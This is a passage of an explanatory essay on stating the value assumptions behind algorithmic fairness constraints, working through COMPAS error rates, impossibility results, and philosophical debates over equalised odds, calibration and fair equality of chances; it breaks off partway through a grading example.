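# Encoding context-dependent value assumptions in formal fairness constraints

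## Error rates, fairness criteria and specifications

A fairness constraint is a mathematical condition on a model's predictions or decisions that is meant to make them fair. Courts, banks and employers use statistical models to predict who will be arrested again, repay a loan or do well in a job, and researchers have proposed many such conditions for these models. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) lists eleven. A typical one requires the model to make mistakes equally often about different racial groups, which software can check in seconds given the data.

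It is harder to establish whether meeting the condition makes the decisions fair. That depends on how a decision affects a person, who has an equal claim to a good outcome, how trustworthy the records are, and where the model is used. Some of this is fact, and the rest consists of value assumptions, which are stated moral judgements on which the fairness of satisfying the constraint depends, such as whose errors matter and why. An extended specification is a fairness constraint together with its value assumptions, its factual assumptions and its intended context. Writing one requires knowing how the error rates differ and what engineers mean by a specification.

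### Rates from one table

The standard example is COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool from the company Northpointe. It scores a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using a questionnaire on matters such as prior arrests, employment and housing. Race is not among the questions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for new arrests within two years. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, its reporters treated every score above the "low" band as a prediction that the person would reoffend. For Black defendants the counts were:

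| | Low risk (1–4) | Higher risk (5–10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| New arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| Total | 1,522 | 2,174 | 3,696 |

This is a confusion table, which compares predictions with recorded outcomes. Here, the prediction is whether a defendant will be arrested again. Each rate below is one number in the table divided by another, and the last column gives the same rate for white defendants.

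| Rate | Definition | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group that has the trait, according to the recorded outcomes | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate | Among people without the trait, the share the model wrongly predicts to have it | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| True positive rate | Among people with the trait, the share the model correctly predicts to have it | 1,369 of 1,901 (72%) | 505 of 966 (52%) |
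| False discovery rate | Among people the model predicts to have the trait, the share who do not have it | 805 of 2,174 (37%) | 349 of 854 (41%) |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 805 of 3,696 (22%) | 349 of 2,454 (14%) |

The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, so 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants.

Three of these rows have the same 805 people over different denominators, which even careful writers mix up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as what is actually the false discovery rate. ProPublica made the same mistake in one passage of a later article, describing its 45% as a share of the higher-risk defendants. The table follows Hedden, who calculates the false positive rate among people who are actually negative. In Broward County the mistake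 would reverse the finding, since Black defendants have the higher false positive rate but white defendants have a slightly higher false discovery rate.

### The criteria

Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines it more generally as statistical independence between the prediction and group membership, given the true outcome. Philosophers also call this separation. A looser variant, equal opportunity, covers only people with the desirable outcome. In lending, for example, people who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. Engineers can impose either condition on an existing score without retraining the model, by setting a different cut-off for each group. Equalised odds sometimes also requires randomising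 those cut-offs.

Predictive parity requires that a given prediction be correct equally often in every group. For the higher-risk rating, this means equal false discovery rates. Calibration applies the same requirement to each score, so among defendants who score 7, the same share of each group should go on to reoffend. Philosophers call this family of conditions sufficiency. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a particular cut-off. This can happen when one group's flagged members cluster just above the cut-off while another group's sit near the top of the scale.

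Statistical parity requires that an equal share of each group receive the positive decision. COMPAS would fail this criterion badly if only the defendants it rated low-risk were released before trial, because 41% of Black defendants and 65% of white defendants would be released. Statistical parity is the only group criterion here that needs no record of true outcomes. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) say in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that this helps explain its popularity in legal and professional frameworks. Ignoring true outcomes is also its weakness. Hardt and colleagues object that a bank could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, and that it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ.

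*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed individual fairness, which compares individuals instead of groups and requires that any two who are similar for the task at hand receive similar treatment. Someone has to supply a measure of similarity for each task, and the difference between two people's chances of each outcome may not exceed their distance on that measure.

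### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, mainly because of the tool's error rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

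Northpointe responded that its scores satisfied predictive parity. A higher-risk rating proved correct for 63% of the Black defendants who received it and 59% of the white defendants, which the company regarded as equal treatment. Flores and colleagues separately reported that the scores were also well calibrated. Northpointe did not deny the gap in error rates, but called it a natural consequence of applying unbiased scoring rules to groups with different score distributions. It dismissed the error figures as being of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". The dismissal has some logic, because a judge sees the rating before the outcome is known. The judge can act on how often such ratings are right, but cannot identify the people who will never reoffend.

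In its reply, ProPublica took the position of defendants who do not reoffend. These defendants care about their chance of being rated higher-risk anyway, and in Broward County that chance was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica's reporters that a tool might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

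The choice of cut-off explains little of the imbalance, although some critics blamed it because ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. Chouldechova found a significant imbalance at a much stricter cut-off too, and when ProPublica counted only the "high" band as a prediction of reoffending, the ratio between the groups' false positive rates grew to about three to one.

### Why the two sides could not both have their way

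The criteria conflict for an arithmetical reason. Write p for a group's base rate, FPR and FNR for its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for one minus its false discovery rate. In a group of N people, the model correctly flags p(1 − FNR)N and wrongly flags (1 − p)FPR·N. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is also, by definition, (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal and solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

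FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Predictive parity requires the same positive predictive value (PPV) in every group. If the base rates differ, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across groups unless the model makes no mistakes.

Suppose a model flags people for a trait in two groups of 1,000. In each group, 60% of its flags are correct, and it misses 30% of the people who have the trait. The base rate in the first group is 50%, so the model catches 350 of the 500 people with the trait. For 60% of its flags to be correct, it must also wrongly flag about 233 of the 500 people without the trait, a false positive rate of about 47%. The base rate in the second group is 20%, so the model catches 140 of the 200 people with the trait and wrongly flags about 93 of the other 800, a false positive rate of about 12%.

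Closing that gap requires a trade-off. If the first group's false positive rate must fall to 12% while 60% of flags remain correct, the model can identify only about 18% of the people in that group who have the trait, down from 70%. If both of the first group's error rates must instead match the second group's, 86% of flags are correct in the first group and 60% in the second, so a decision-maker who knows this has a reason to interpret the same flag differently depending on the person's group.

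*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a processing error that left too many reoffenders in the Broward County data. Correcting it lowers the two-year reoffending rate for all defendants from 45.1% to 36.2% but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds. By the identity, however, PPV must fall when the base rate falls and those two rates stay fixed, so a higher-risk rating was probably right less often than Northpointe's figures of 63% and 59% indicate.

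Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores that represent probabilities. Their first condition is calibration within each group, so that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 have the trait. The second is that people who have the trait get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who lack it do too. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

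The proof starts from calibration, which makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people without the trait and y that of people with it; then (1 − p)x + py = p. If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation gives two different lines, which cross only at x = 0, y = 1, where prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The argument does not depend on how the scores are produced, so the same limit applies to a human judge's estimates.

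Statistical parity also conflicts with equalised odds. Bargh and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank where 2,000 of 6,000 older applicants would repay a mortgage and 200 of 2,000 younger ones would. The bank's model selects 30% of each group, and 30% of both the good and the bad payers within each group. It satisfies both criteria exactly but does no better than drawing names at random. When base rates are unequal, only such a model can satisfy both.

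These theorems establish that anyone who writes a fairness constraint for groups with different base rates has to choose among the criteria. They do not settle which of them, if any, fairness requires, and philosophers disagree about this.

### Specification, verification and validation

In software engineering, a specification states precisely what a system must do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* follows the philosopher Raymond Turner's account, in which a specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over the system. If the system doesn't match its specification, the engineer corrects the system, whereas if it doesn't match a model made when planning it, the engineer corrects the model. A fairness constraint gains this authority once it is part of a specification. If the constraint requires equal false positive rates and a tool's rates differ,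 the tool is defective by definition and someone has to change it.

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification is the right one. The software engineer Barry Boehm described the difference as building the product right versus building the right product, a formula that *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) quotes. Similarly, in NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification proves that the product complies with each written requirement, and validation shows that it achieves its intended purpose in its intended environment for its typical users.

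A system can satisfy its formal specification and still not do what was intended. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give the example of a program that should sort a list. The specification requires the output to be in increasing order, but not to contain the same items as the input. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list can therefore be formally proved correct, because an empty list has nothing out of order. Their test set includes 182 small programs whose specifications do not match their plain-English descriptions, and all of them pass formal verification. The designers of the underlying benchmark selected for that, so the figure does not indicate how often such mismatches occur in practice, but it does show that a proof does not protect against them.

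A tool can satisfy equalised odds without distinguishing between defendants. If it rates every defendant as higher risk, its true and false positive rates are both 100% in every group, so it meets the constraint exactly, even though a court that jailed people based on its ratings would jail everyone.

Verifying a fairness constraint is mostly statistical. An engineer takes cases with known outcomes, computes the rates for each group and compares them. A small gap in a finite sample may be due to chance, so Hedden states each criterion in terms of expected percentages. Validation cannot be done this way. Hardt and colleagues call criteria such as equalised odds "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of prediction, outcome and group. They prove that two situations can share all of these statistics even though the predictions depend on people's features in different ways,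 which may seem fair in one situation and unfair in the other. No oblivious test can distinguish the two, however much data the engineer collects.

The COMPAS dispute was largely a disagreement about validation. ProPublica accepted that higher-risk ratings were about equally accurate for both groups, and Northpointe explained the gap in error rates without denying it. Each thought the other had the wrong specification. A reader spots the mistake in the sorting program at once because everyone knows what sorting is for. People have no such shared understanding of bail decisions, so a reviewer who has only the formula cannot validate it until whoever chose it writes down why the people the tool scores would be owed equal error rates, or equal predictive value.

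## Finding what an equal-error-rate constraint leaves unsaid

Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, argue that the moral reason for a fairness constraint belongs in the specification, next to the formula. They start from the idea that fairness depends on context, so the same system can be fair in one setting and unfair in another. Usefulness also depends on context, since the last free chair at a dinner table is more useful than a chair in a bare room. For a machine-learning system, the setting includes the society, the type of decision, the data, the algorithm, the people affected and the period, because ideas of fairness change.

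Engineers normally give a system an error measure to minimise and, if they care about fairness, a constraint to satisfy while minimising it. Deng and Varzi regard the constraint as only syntax. It specifies which numbers must match, but not what a match means for the people concerned. They want domain experts to supply that meaning in a "normative specification" at the start of the project. In their example, the constraint equalises false positive rates, and an added clause states the value assumption that justifies this, "the moral motivation for long-run diversity" between the two groups.

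To show why the formula needs such a clause, they contrast hiring with criminal recidivism. In hiring, a false positive is an unfit applicant who gets the job, and a false negative is a fit applicant who doesn't. They consider the false negative worse, since an employer can dismiss a bad hire but a rejected applicant gets no second chance. They write that in recidivism, equal false positives might wrongly keep more members of a minority in jail and so prolong an existing injustice, and that a court might need a different definition of fairness.

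### Testing the contrast

Deng and Varzi describe equalised odds as a condition on false positive rates, omitting its requirement that true positive rates also be equal. Their hiring example depends on that requirement. Without it, an employer could hire 90% of the fit men and 40% of the fit women, as long as unfit men and unfit women were hired at the same rate. In recidivism, a false positive puts someone in jail needlessly, so a condition on false positives addresses the harm that worries them. The constraint they describe therefore suits recidivism better than hiring, the opposite of what they conclude. Their general point still holds, because the formula is identical in both settings even though a "false positive" is a bad hire in one and a needless detention in the other.

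Equal false positive rates do not by themselves cause a larger share of a minority to be wrongly jailed. The share of a group that the tool wrongly flags is the group's false positive rate multiplied by the share of its members without the trait, so at equal rates the tool wrongly flags a smaller share of the group with the higher base rate. Suppose that 50% of minority defendants and 20% of majority defendants would reoffend, and that the false positive rate is 20% for both. The tool then wrongly flags 10% of minority defendants (20% of the 50% who would not reoffend) and 16% of majority defendants (20% of the 80% who would not).

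The worry returns under several further assumptions, and an author who relies on one of them must state it. One is that detention harms minority defendants more, perhaps because they more often lose a job or a home over it. If the average harm to each one detained is more than 1.6 times as great, the minority suffers more harm per defendant even with a rate of 10% against the majority's 16%. The harm from an error can vary enormously, and *Evidence Without Injustice* lists harms of algorithmic error that run from unnecessary stops to fatal shootings.

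The percentages above are also shares of defendants, not of residents. If police bring 40 of every 1,000 minority residents and 20 of every 1,000 majority residents before a court, the tool wrongly flags 4 per 1,000 minority residents and 3.2 per 1,000 majority residents.

Biased arrest data can have a similar effect. Suppose the police later rearrest 500 of 1,000 minority defendants, and 100 of those arrests are mistaken. A tool that flags 70% of the people with a recorded arrest flags 70 of these 100, and all 70 count as correct predictions in the data. The tool has therefore flagged 170 of 600 innocent people, rather than the recorded 100 of 500. Its true false positive rate is 28% and its false positive share is 17%, above the majority's 16%, although the recorded rates are still equal.

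The method of equalising the rates matters too. Deng and Varzi do not say whether "more" of a minority in jail means more than in the other group or more than before. If a tool starts with a false positive rate of 10% for the minority and 20% for the majority, an engineer can equalise the rates by lowering the minority's cut-off. The tool then wrongly flags twice as many minority defendants as before, and nobody in the majority gains. Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* describes a similar case from the philosopher Clinton Castro. A system applies a lower threshold for "high risk" to women so that their false positive rate matches men's, which burdens some women to make up for the behaviour of men.

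The diversity clause also needs the factual assumption that equal false positive rates produce diversity. Suppose an employer satisfies equalised odds, with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. If 50% of applicants in the first group and 20% in the second are fit for the job, the employer hires 45% of the first group's applicants and 30% of the second's. If the unfit hires later lose their jobs, 35% and 14% of applicants remain employed.

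*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes a sharper mismatch in a college admissions example. Several popular formal definitions of fairness led to a class that was less diverse and less academically prepared than the college could have admitted by pursuing those goals directly. One definition required the college to admit every applicant with the same probability. The example doesn't show what equal false positive rates do in hiring, but an author who justifies a constraint by appealing to diversity has to check that the constraint produces it.

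### The Chinese Room

Deng and Varzi support their call for human experts with John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a rule book for manipulating the symbols. The answers look fluent, but the person doesn't understand them, and Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding. Deng and Varzi hold that machine-learning algorithms are likewise only "symbol-crunching" without a normative specification.

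An equal-error-rate formula determines so little that its value assumptions need to be stated even for a reader who understands it fully. A judge who reads only that false positive rates must be equal cannot tell whether a positive prediction leads to a job or to jail. Hardt and colleagues support the same conclusion by proving that two situations can share all the relevant statistics and still seem to differ in fairness. Neither argument relies on Searle or on any premise about minds.

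Relying on Searle weakens the case, because philosophers dispute his conclusion and a designer who thinks machines can understand might take that dispute as a reason to leave the clause out. If Searle is right, adding a sentence about diversity only gives the program more symbols to process. The sentence is useful because people can read it and object to it. His argument also gives no special role to domain experts, whose advantage is knowing what a false positive does to someone in their field.

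### Coins and rooms

A clause that gives the reason for requiring equal error rates assumes that there is a good reason. Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, denies that fairness requires equal error rates. The unfairness at issue is toward individuals in virtue of their group, meaning that group membership causes or explains their treatment. A single case in which a plainly fair method violates a criterion is enough to refute the claim that fairness requires that criterion.

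In Hedden's case, everyone in a population receives a coin at random, and chance then sends each person to room A or room B. The coins have different biases, and each carries a label with its true probability of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The method reads the label, takes it as the person's risk score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No other method can be expected to do as well, and this one ignores the rooms. For simplicity, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate:

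| Room | Coins | Prediction | Land heads | Land tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 labelled 0.75 | Heads | 9 | 3 |
| A | 8 labelled 0.125 | Tails | 1 | 7 |
| B | 10 labelled 0.6 | Heads | 6 | 4 |
| B | 10 labelled 0.4 | Tails | 4 | 6 |

In each room, 10 of the 20 coins land heads, so the base rates are equal and the impossibility theorems do not apply. Yet the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B. The true positive rates are 90% and 60%, the false discovery rates are 25% and 40%, and the shares predicted to land heads are 60% and 50%. The method therefore violates equalised odds, predictive parity and statistical parity. It satisfies only one of Hedden's eleven criteria, calibration within groups.

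The gaps arise because room A contains mostly clear cases and room B contains borderline ones, with coins close to 0.5. Anyone who reads the labels will make more mistakes about room B. Error rates depend on how far people are from the cut-off as well as on where it is, which is known as the problem of infra-marginality.

Hedden answers the objection that predictions about coins have no consequences by noting that prizes and penalties could be attached to them without treating anyone differently because of their room. The argument also doesn't require the coins to be distributed fairly. If people acquired their traits through an unjust process and were then assigned to rooms by chance, the same gaps in error rates could appear without any unfairness to people in virtue of their room. Hedden concedes that race is different, because it is a basis of historical oppression and influences both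 people's features and their behaviour. This concession is consistent with the claim that equal error rates are not a universal requirement, but someone writing a specification for a court still doesn't know whether fairness requires them in that court.

An author persuaded by Hedden would write that people are owed the same interpretation of the same evidence, whatever their group, and would choose calibration to express that assumption. Any constraint on error rates would then need a reason that doesn't concern the prediction itself. Hedden allows for such reasons, since the unfairness may lie in the decision based on the prediction or in society. Possible remedies include different risk thresholds for different groups, criminal justice reform and reparations.

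### Predictions from other people's records

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept Hedden's coin case, in which each label describes the person's own coin, but deny that it extends to most real predictions. Someone can find a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but a court cannot repeatedly release the same defendant to measure how often they reoffend, so the developers of COMPAS used data on thousands of other defendants. On this view, the case shows that predictions from a person's own data can be fair with unequal error rates, but not that predictions from other people's data can be.

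Car insurance shows why the difference might matter morally. An insurer that sets a customer's premium using only that customer's driving record charges them for their own conduct, while one that uses the records of similar drivers may charge a careful customer for strangers' accidents. Viganò and colleagues connect this with the principle that we should treat people as individuals, which several philosophers defend and others reject. They also cite interviews in which some participants accepted predictions based on a person's own past but objected to predictions based on other people's. Other considerations can outweigh the principle, as when an emergency doctor uses statistics about a patient's race because this makes the patient more likely to survive.

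The argument from this to equalised odds is indirect. If it is wrong, other things being equal, to judge people by others' records, a large public benefit might justify doing so only if the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups. Equalised odds could make it proportionate. Viganò and colleagues claim only that Hedden has not ruled this out, and they leave "proportionate" undefined. The definition matters because, in the bail example above, mistakes harm the same share of people who would not reoffend in each group, but 10% of all people in one group and 16% in the other.

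Fleisher replies with a modified coin case. A factory produces coins in runs that share the same bias, and someone labels each coin according to how earlier coins from its run behaved. Society then uses the predictions to distribute a scarce good that it has decided to allocate by lottery. The labels now depend on inference from other cases, and the method still seems fair. This answers part of the objection by showing that inference from similar cases is not unfair in itself. But Viganò and colleagues had already said that the source of the data has no moral importance for coins. They worry about inferring a person's conduct from the conduct of strangers, which the coin case does not involve.

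Their argument would add the value assumption that judging people by others' records needs a justification, and that public benefit justifies it only if the groups bear the harm of mistakes proportionately. The author would still have to define the proportion.

### What counts as an error

The philosopher David Gray Grant defends equalised odds by changing what counts as an error. His version compares a prediction with whether the person qualified for the better treatment at the time of the decision, rather than with what happened afterwards. A defendant might qualify for release by posing a low risk, whatever they go on to do. Fairness then requires that equally qualified people have the same chance of a mistaken classification in every group. In the coin case, a person with a 0.6 coin is more likely than not to get heads, even if the coin lands tails. The label-reading method therefore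 makes no mistakes in either room, and the case no longer counts against equalised odds.

The disadvantage is that nobody can observe these errors directly. Court records show whom the police arrested, not how likely each arrest was. Some of the 805 Black defendants whom COMPAS rated higher-risk and the police did not rearrest may have been high-risk but lucky. Grant accepts that people cannot always tell whether a procedure is fair. There is still reason to suspect errors about marginalised groups, because risk factors such as unemployment partly measure a lack of opportunity and can make low-risk people look dangerous.

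Fleisher notes that Grant's version comes close to luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off through bad luck. In a bail specification, Grant's version would add the assumptions that a defendant's claim to release is based on their present risk and that equally low-risk defendants have an equal claim to a correct assessment.

### How much each mistake weighs

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman 2020) distinguishes equal accuracy from equal error rates. As Fleisher explains it, accuracy bears on what a decision-maker should believe about a person, and error rates bear on what the decision-maker should do. Hedden also credits Hellman with a measure of her own, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. A court that considers wrongful detention much worse than wrongful release will set a high cut-off for detention and get a low ratio. If it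 weighs the two errors differently for two groups, their ratios are likely to differ.

At ProPublica's cut-off, the ratio of COMPAS's false positive rate to its false negative rate is 1.6 for Black defendants (45% to 28%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 48%). The tool erred more towards detention for Black defendants and more towards release for white defendants. Hellman treats such a gap as possible evidence of unfairness. It cannot be proof, because in the coin case the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B even though the cut-off is 0.5 in both. The value assumption behind requiring equal ratios is that a court should strike the same balance between the two mistakes for every group.

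Babic and Johnson King (2023) argue in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment* that fairness depends on a decision-maker's relative concern for people in different groups, not on the outcomes those groups receive. The decision-maker's thresholds show this concern. Suppose wrongly detaining someone is k times as bad as wrongly releasing someone, and the defendant will reoffend with probability p. If a wrongful release counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is k(1 − p) from detention and p from release, so detention is better only if p is above k/(k + 1). The threshold is 0.8 when k = 4 and 0.5 when k = 1. A court that detains white defendants above 0.8 and Black defendants above 0.5 therefore treats a wrongful detention as four times as bad as a wrongful release when the defendant is white, but as equally bad when the defendant is Black.

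This approach would add the assumption that a mistake matters equally whoever suffers it. That assumption supports using a single cut-off for everyone and counts against using a different one for each group to achieve equalised odds. An author who wants separate cut-offs has to explain why mistakes about one group should weigh more.

### Background injustice

In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) agree that the label reader does nothing unjust in the coin rooms, because its uneven performance is an innocent statistical artefact, neither room is disadvantaged, nothing is at stake, and the rooms have no history of injustice. They argue that the game would start to seem less fair if people played it repeatedly for real benefits and burdens, and that a background of systematic injustice would make it worse. Hedden thinks that adding payoffs changes nothing, so the two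 sides have different intuitions about that case.

Under the principle that Lazar and Stone propose, a model is predictively just only if no one can improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. This does not require equal error rates. A tool with false positive rates of 30% for a disadvantaged group and 20% for everyone else could pass if every way of narrowing the gap would make it far worse for the others. Equal rates of 30% could still fail the test if better data would halve the disadvantaged group's rate with little loss of accuracy for everyone else. The seriousness of a failure depends partly on its cause. One of Lazar and Stone's examples is exam-monitoring software that works worse on darker skin, in part because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm. Seriousness also depends on who endorses the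 model, and a state or large company is more culpable than a small contractor.

Lazar and Stone deliberately assess predictions separately from decisions. Otherwise, a court would justify its decision by the prediction and the prediction by the decisions it leads to, which is circular. Engineers could also adjust a model to bring about their own idea of a just society and bypass the democratic process. Lazar and Stone therefore suggest testing performance across a range of reasonable thresholds and leaving the choice of threshold to whoever has the authority to make it. The value assumption would name the disadvantaged groups and state how much loss of performance for others is justified to improve performance for them.

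### Calibration and base rates

Calibration, the only criterion that the coin case doesn't rule out, has critics too. The usual argument for it is that a calibrated score means the same thing for members of every group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that every person belongs to many groups. For example, suppose that everyone in eight equally large groups, divided by race, sex and age, has a risk score of 8. The outcome occurs for 80% of the Black people, the white people and the people of each of the two ages, but for 92.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women. For Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, the score indicates a probability of 80% if we consider her as a white person, 67.5% as a woman and 70% as a 20-year-old white woman.

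Calibration by race does not settle which figure is right for Emily. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Only a perfect predictor avoids it, because it is calibrated for every possible group. Hu thinks stylised examples hide the problem, because people in the coin case belong to a room and to no other group. An author who requires calibration therefore has to state which groups count and why. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen questions the calibration requirement itself, arguing that we do not regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias.

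Calibration may also permit too much. In a case that Fleisher discusses, the philosopher Benjamin Eva imagines a bank that scores loan applicants purely by zip code in order to discriminate against Black applicants. Suppose that 10% of applicants default in one area and 20% in another, whatever their race, and that the bank gives everyone in the first area a risk score of 10 out of 100 and everyone in the second a score of 90. Black and white applicants with the same score then default at the same rate, which satisfies the weaker form of calibration that does not require scores to equal probabilities. If 80% of white applicants live in the first area and 80% of Black applicants live in the second, 12% of white applicants and 18% of Black applicants default, a difference of 6 points, but their average scores are 26 and 74, a difference of 48.

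Eva's alternative, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. The bank fails it badly. The coin method passes, because the average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room. *Reevaluating COMPAS* measured the tool's departure from base rate tracking in four ways and found significant deviations each time. The value assumption behind this criterion is that a tool may separate groups only as far as their base rates differ. The criterion relies heavily on recorded base rates, and an author would have to defend that reliance if the records came from biased policing.

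### Criteria as evidence

Researchers are still looking for the right fairness criterion. Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, modifies the conflicting criteria to make them more compatible. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues that procedural fairness rests on a single formal criterion. Fleisher thinks that no statistical criterion is either necessary or sufficient for fairness, because counterexamples are easy to construct.

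In one case, a city has to decide which houses to treat for lead paint. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead in their homes, and missing a house could poison a child. Since treatment is comparatively cheap, the city gives every house the maximum score and treats them all. Black homeowners with that score are more likely to have lead than other homeowners with the same score, which violates calibration. The average scores are equal although the base rates differ, which violates base rate tracking. Yet nobody has a reasonable complaint, because every house is treated. In another case, from Castro, a court offers free anger-management counselling to defendants at high risk of violence. Among defendants who would not have been violent, men are more likely than women to receive the offer, so the false positive rates differ, but the people wrongly classified as high risk are offered help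 rather than jailed.

A natural response, which Fleisher calls contextualism, is that each criterion is necessary in its own context. Deng and Varzi's advice to use a different definition for recidivism fits this view well. Fleisher tests it on a scheme that gives money to students who would otherwise drop out. Equal error rates seem right there, because without them students from a marginalised group might miss out more often. If the school also directs extra money to Black students to redress past wrongs, the error rates diverge, but the scheme still seems fair, at least to those who accept affirmative action. A contextualist could reply that the school's aim is part of the context, but Fleisher considers this reply ad hoc. It is less ad hoc for someone writing an extended specification, who has to state the aim anyway.

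Fleisher proposes that satisfying or violating a criterion provides evidence about fairness. A suspect's fingerprints on a weapon are evidence of guilt, even though a murderer can wear gloves and an innocent person's weapon can be stolen. In the same way, unequal false positive rates can be strong evidence of unfairness without being what makes a system unfair. The strength of this evidence depends on what the evaluator knows. The evaluator should use the moral principles that apply and what is known about the setting to work out what a fair system's results would look like, then compare them with the actual results.

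Further information can defeat evidence about a tool's fairness in two ways. First, it can remove the connection between a gap in false positive rates and unfairness. If consumers use a credit score to judge their own ability to repay, one would expect a fair score to be calibrated and, where base rates differ, to have unequal false positive rates. The gap is then not evidence of unfairness. Second, further information can provide stronger evidence for the opposite conclusion. COMPAS is roughly calibrated, which counts in its favour, but Fleisher judges that its gap in false positive rates matters more, because the question in pretrial detention is who bears the burden of unnecessary imprisonment.

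Treating a criterion as evidence also limits its use as a constraint. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, partly with cases where equalising them makes some people worse off and helps no one. In Broward County, one could equalise the rates by raising white defendants' scores until 45% of those not rearrested were rated higher-risk. That would wrongly flag about 320 more white defendants and leave every Black defendant's rating unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some scholars regard fairness as inherently comparative, so what a person is due depends on how others fare. They might say the change removes a complaint of unfairness. Fleisher calls the change "news management" because it alters the evidence without altering the cause.

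Someone who followed Fleisher in writing the specification for a bail tool would state that innocent defendants should face similar risks of detention whatever their race, so a gap in false positive rates is a reason to investigate policing, the records and the score's inputs. They would also list the explanations that could excuse a gap, and forbid engineers to close it merely by raising the other group's scores.

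## Stating what the decision does to people and who has an equal claim

The requirement that innocent defendants face similar risks of detention whatever their race assumes that detention is the harm that matters and that innocence gives defendants an equal claim to avoid it. *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023) proposes a principle that separates these two judgements, so that someone writing a constraint can work out which statistical criterion, if any, follows from them.

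### Fair equality of chances

The principle uses three variables. U is the benefit or harm that a decision brings to the person it is about. J, the justifier, is the feature that justifies giving some people more of U than others, such as need, merit or innocence. G is the person's group. Fair equality of chances holds if people with the same J have the same expected U whatever their group:

E(U | J = j, G = g) = E(U | J = j, G = g′), for every value j and any two groups g and g′

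Loi and colleagues restrict G to socially salient groups, such as races or genders, where membership shapes how people interact in many areas of life. If a court convicts innocent people born on odd dates more often than those born on even dates, some people suffer an injustice, but that difference does not make the court unfair. A lottery can be fair to every group and still give many people what they do not deserve. Loi and colleagues present the principle as a necessary condition of fairness, so a procedure that satisfies it may still be unfair for other reasons.

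Loi and colleagues also use the restriction to salient groups to reply to Hedden. His coin rooms are not socially salient groups, so his example doesn't settle whether unequal error rates between races are unfair. Loi and colleagues rely on intuition to show that they are. If courts convict 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men, the gap seems unfair even to someone who learns that it is caused by something merely correlated with race. Beigang disagrees about a similar case, in which a tool makes more mistakes about young people and one ethnic group happens to be younger. He considers the tool fair to that group, while Loi and colleagues consider it unfair if the correlation is a stable fact about the society. An author who adopts the principle therefore has to state, as a value assumption, that gaps between salient groups matter even when membership does not cause them.

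### The graded papers

Loi and colleagues illustrate the choice of J and U with an example adapted from Long. A fallible teacher grades 606 papers, 303 by Buddhist students and 303 by Muslim students. Each paper objectively deserves an A or a B.

| | Graded A | Graded B |
|---|---|---|
| Buddhist students who wrote A papers | 2 | 100 |
| Buddhist students who wrote B papers | 1 | 200 |
| Muslim students who wrote A papers | 200 | 1 |
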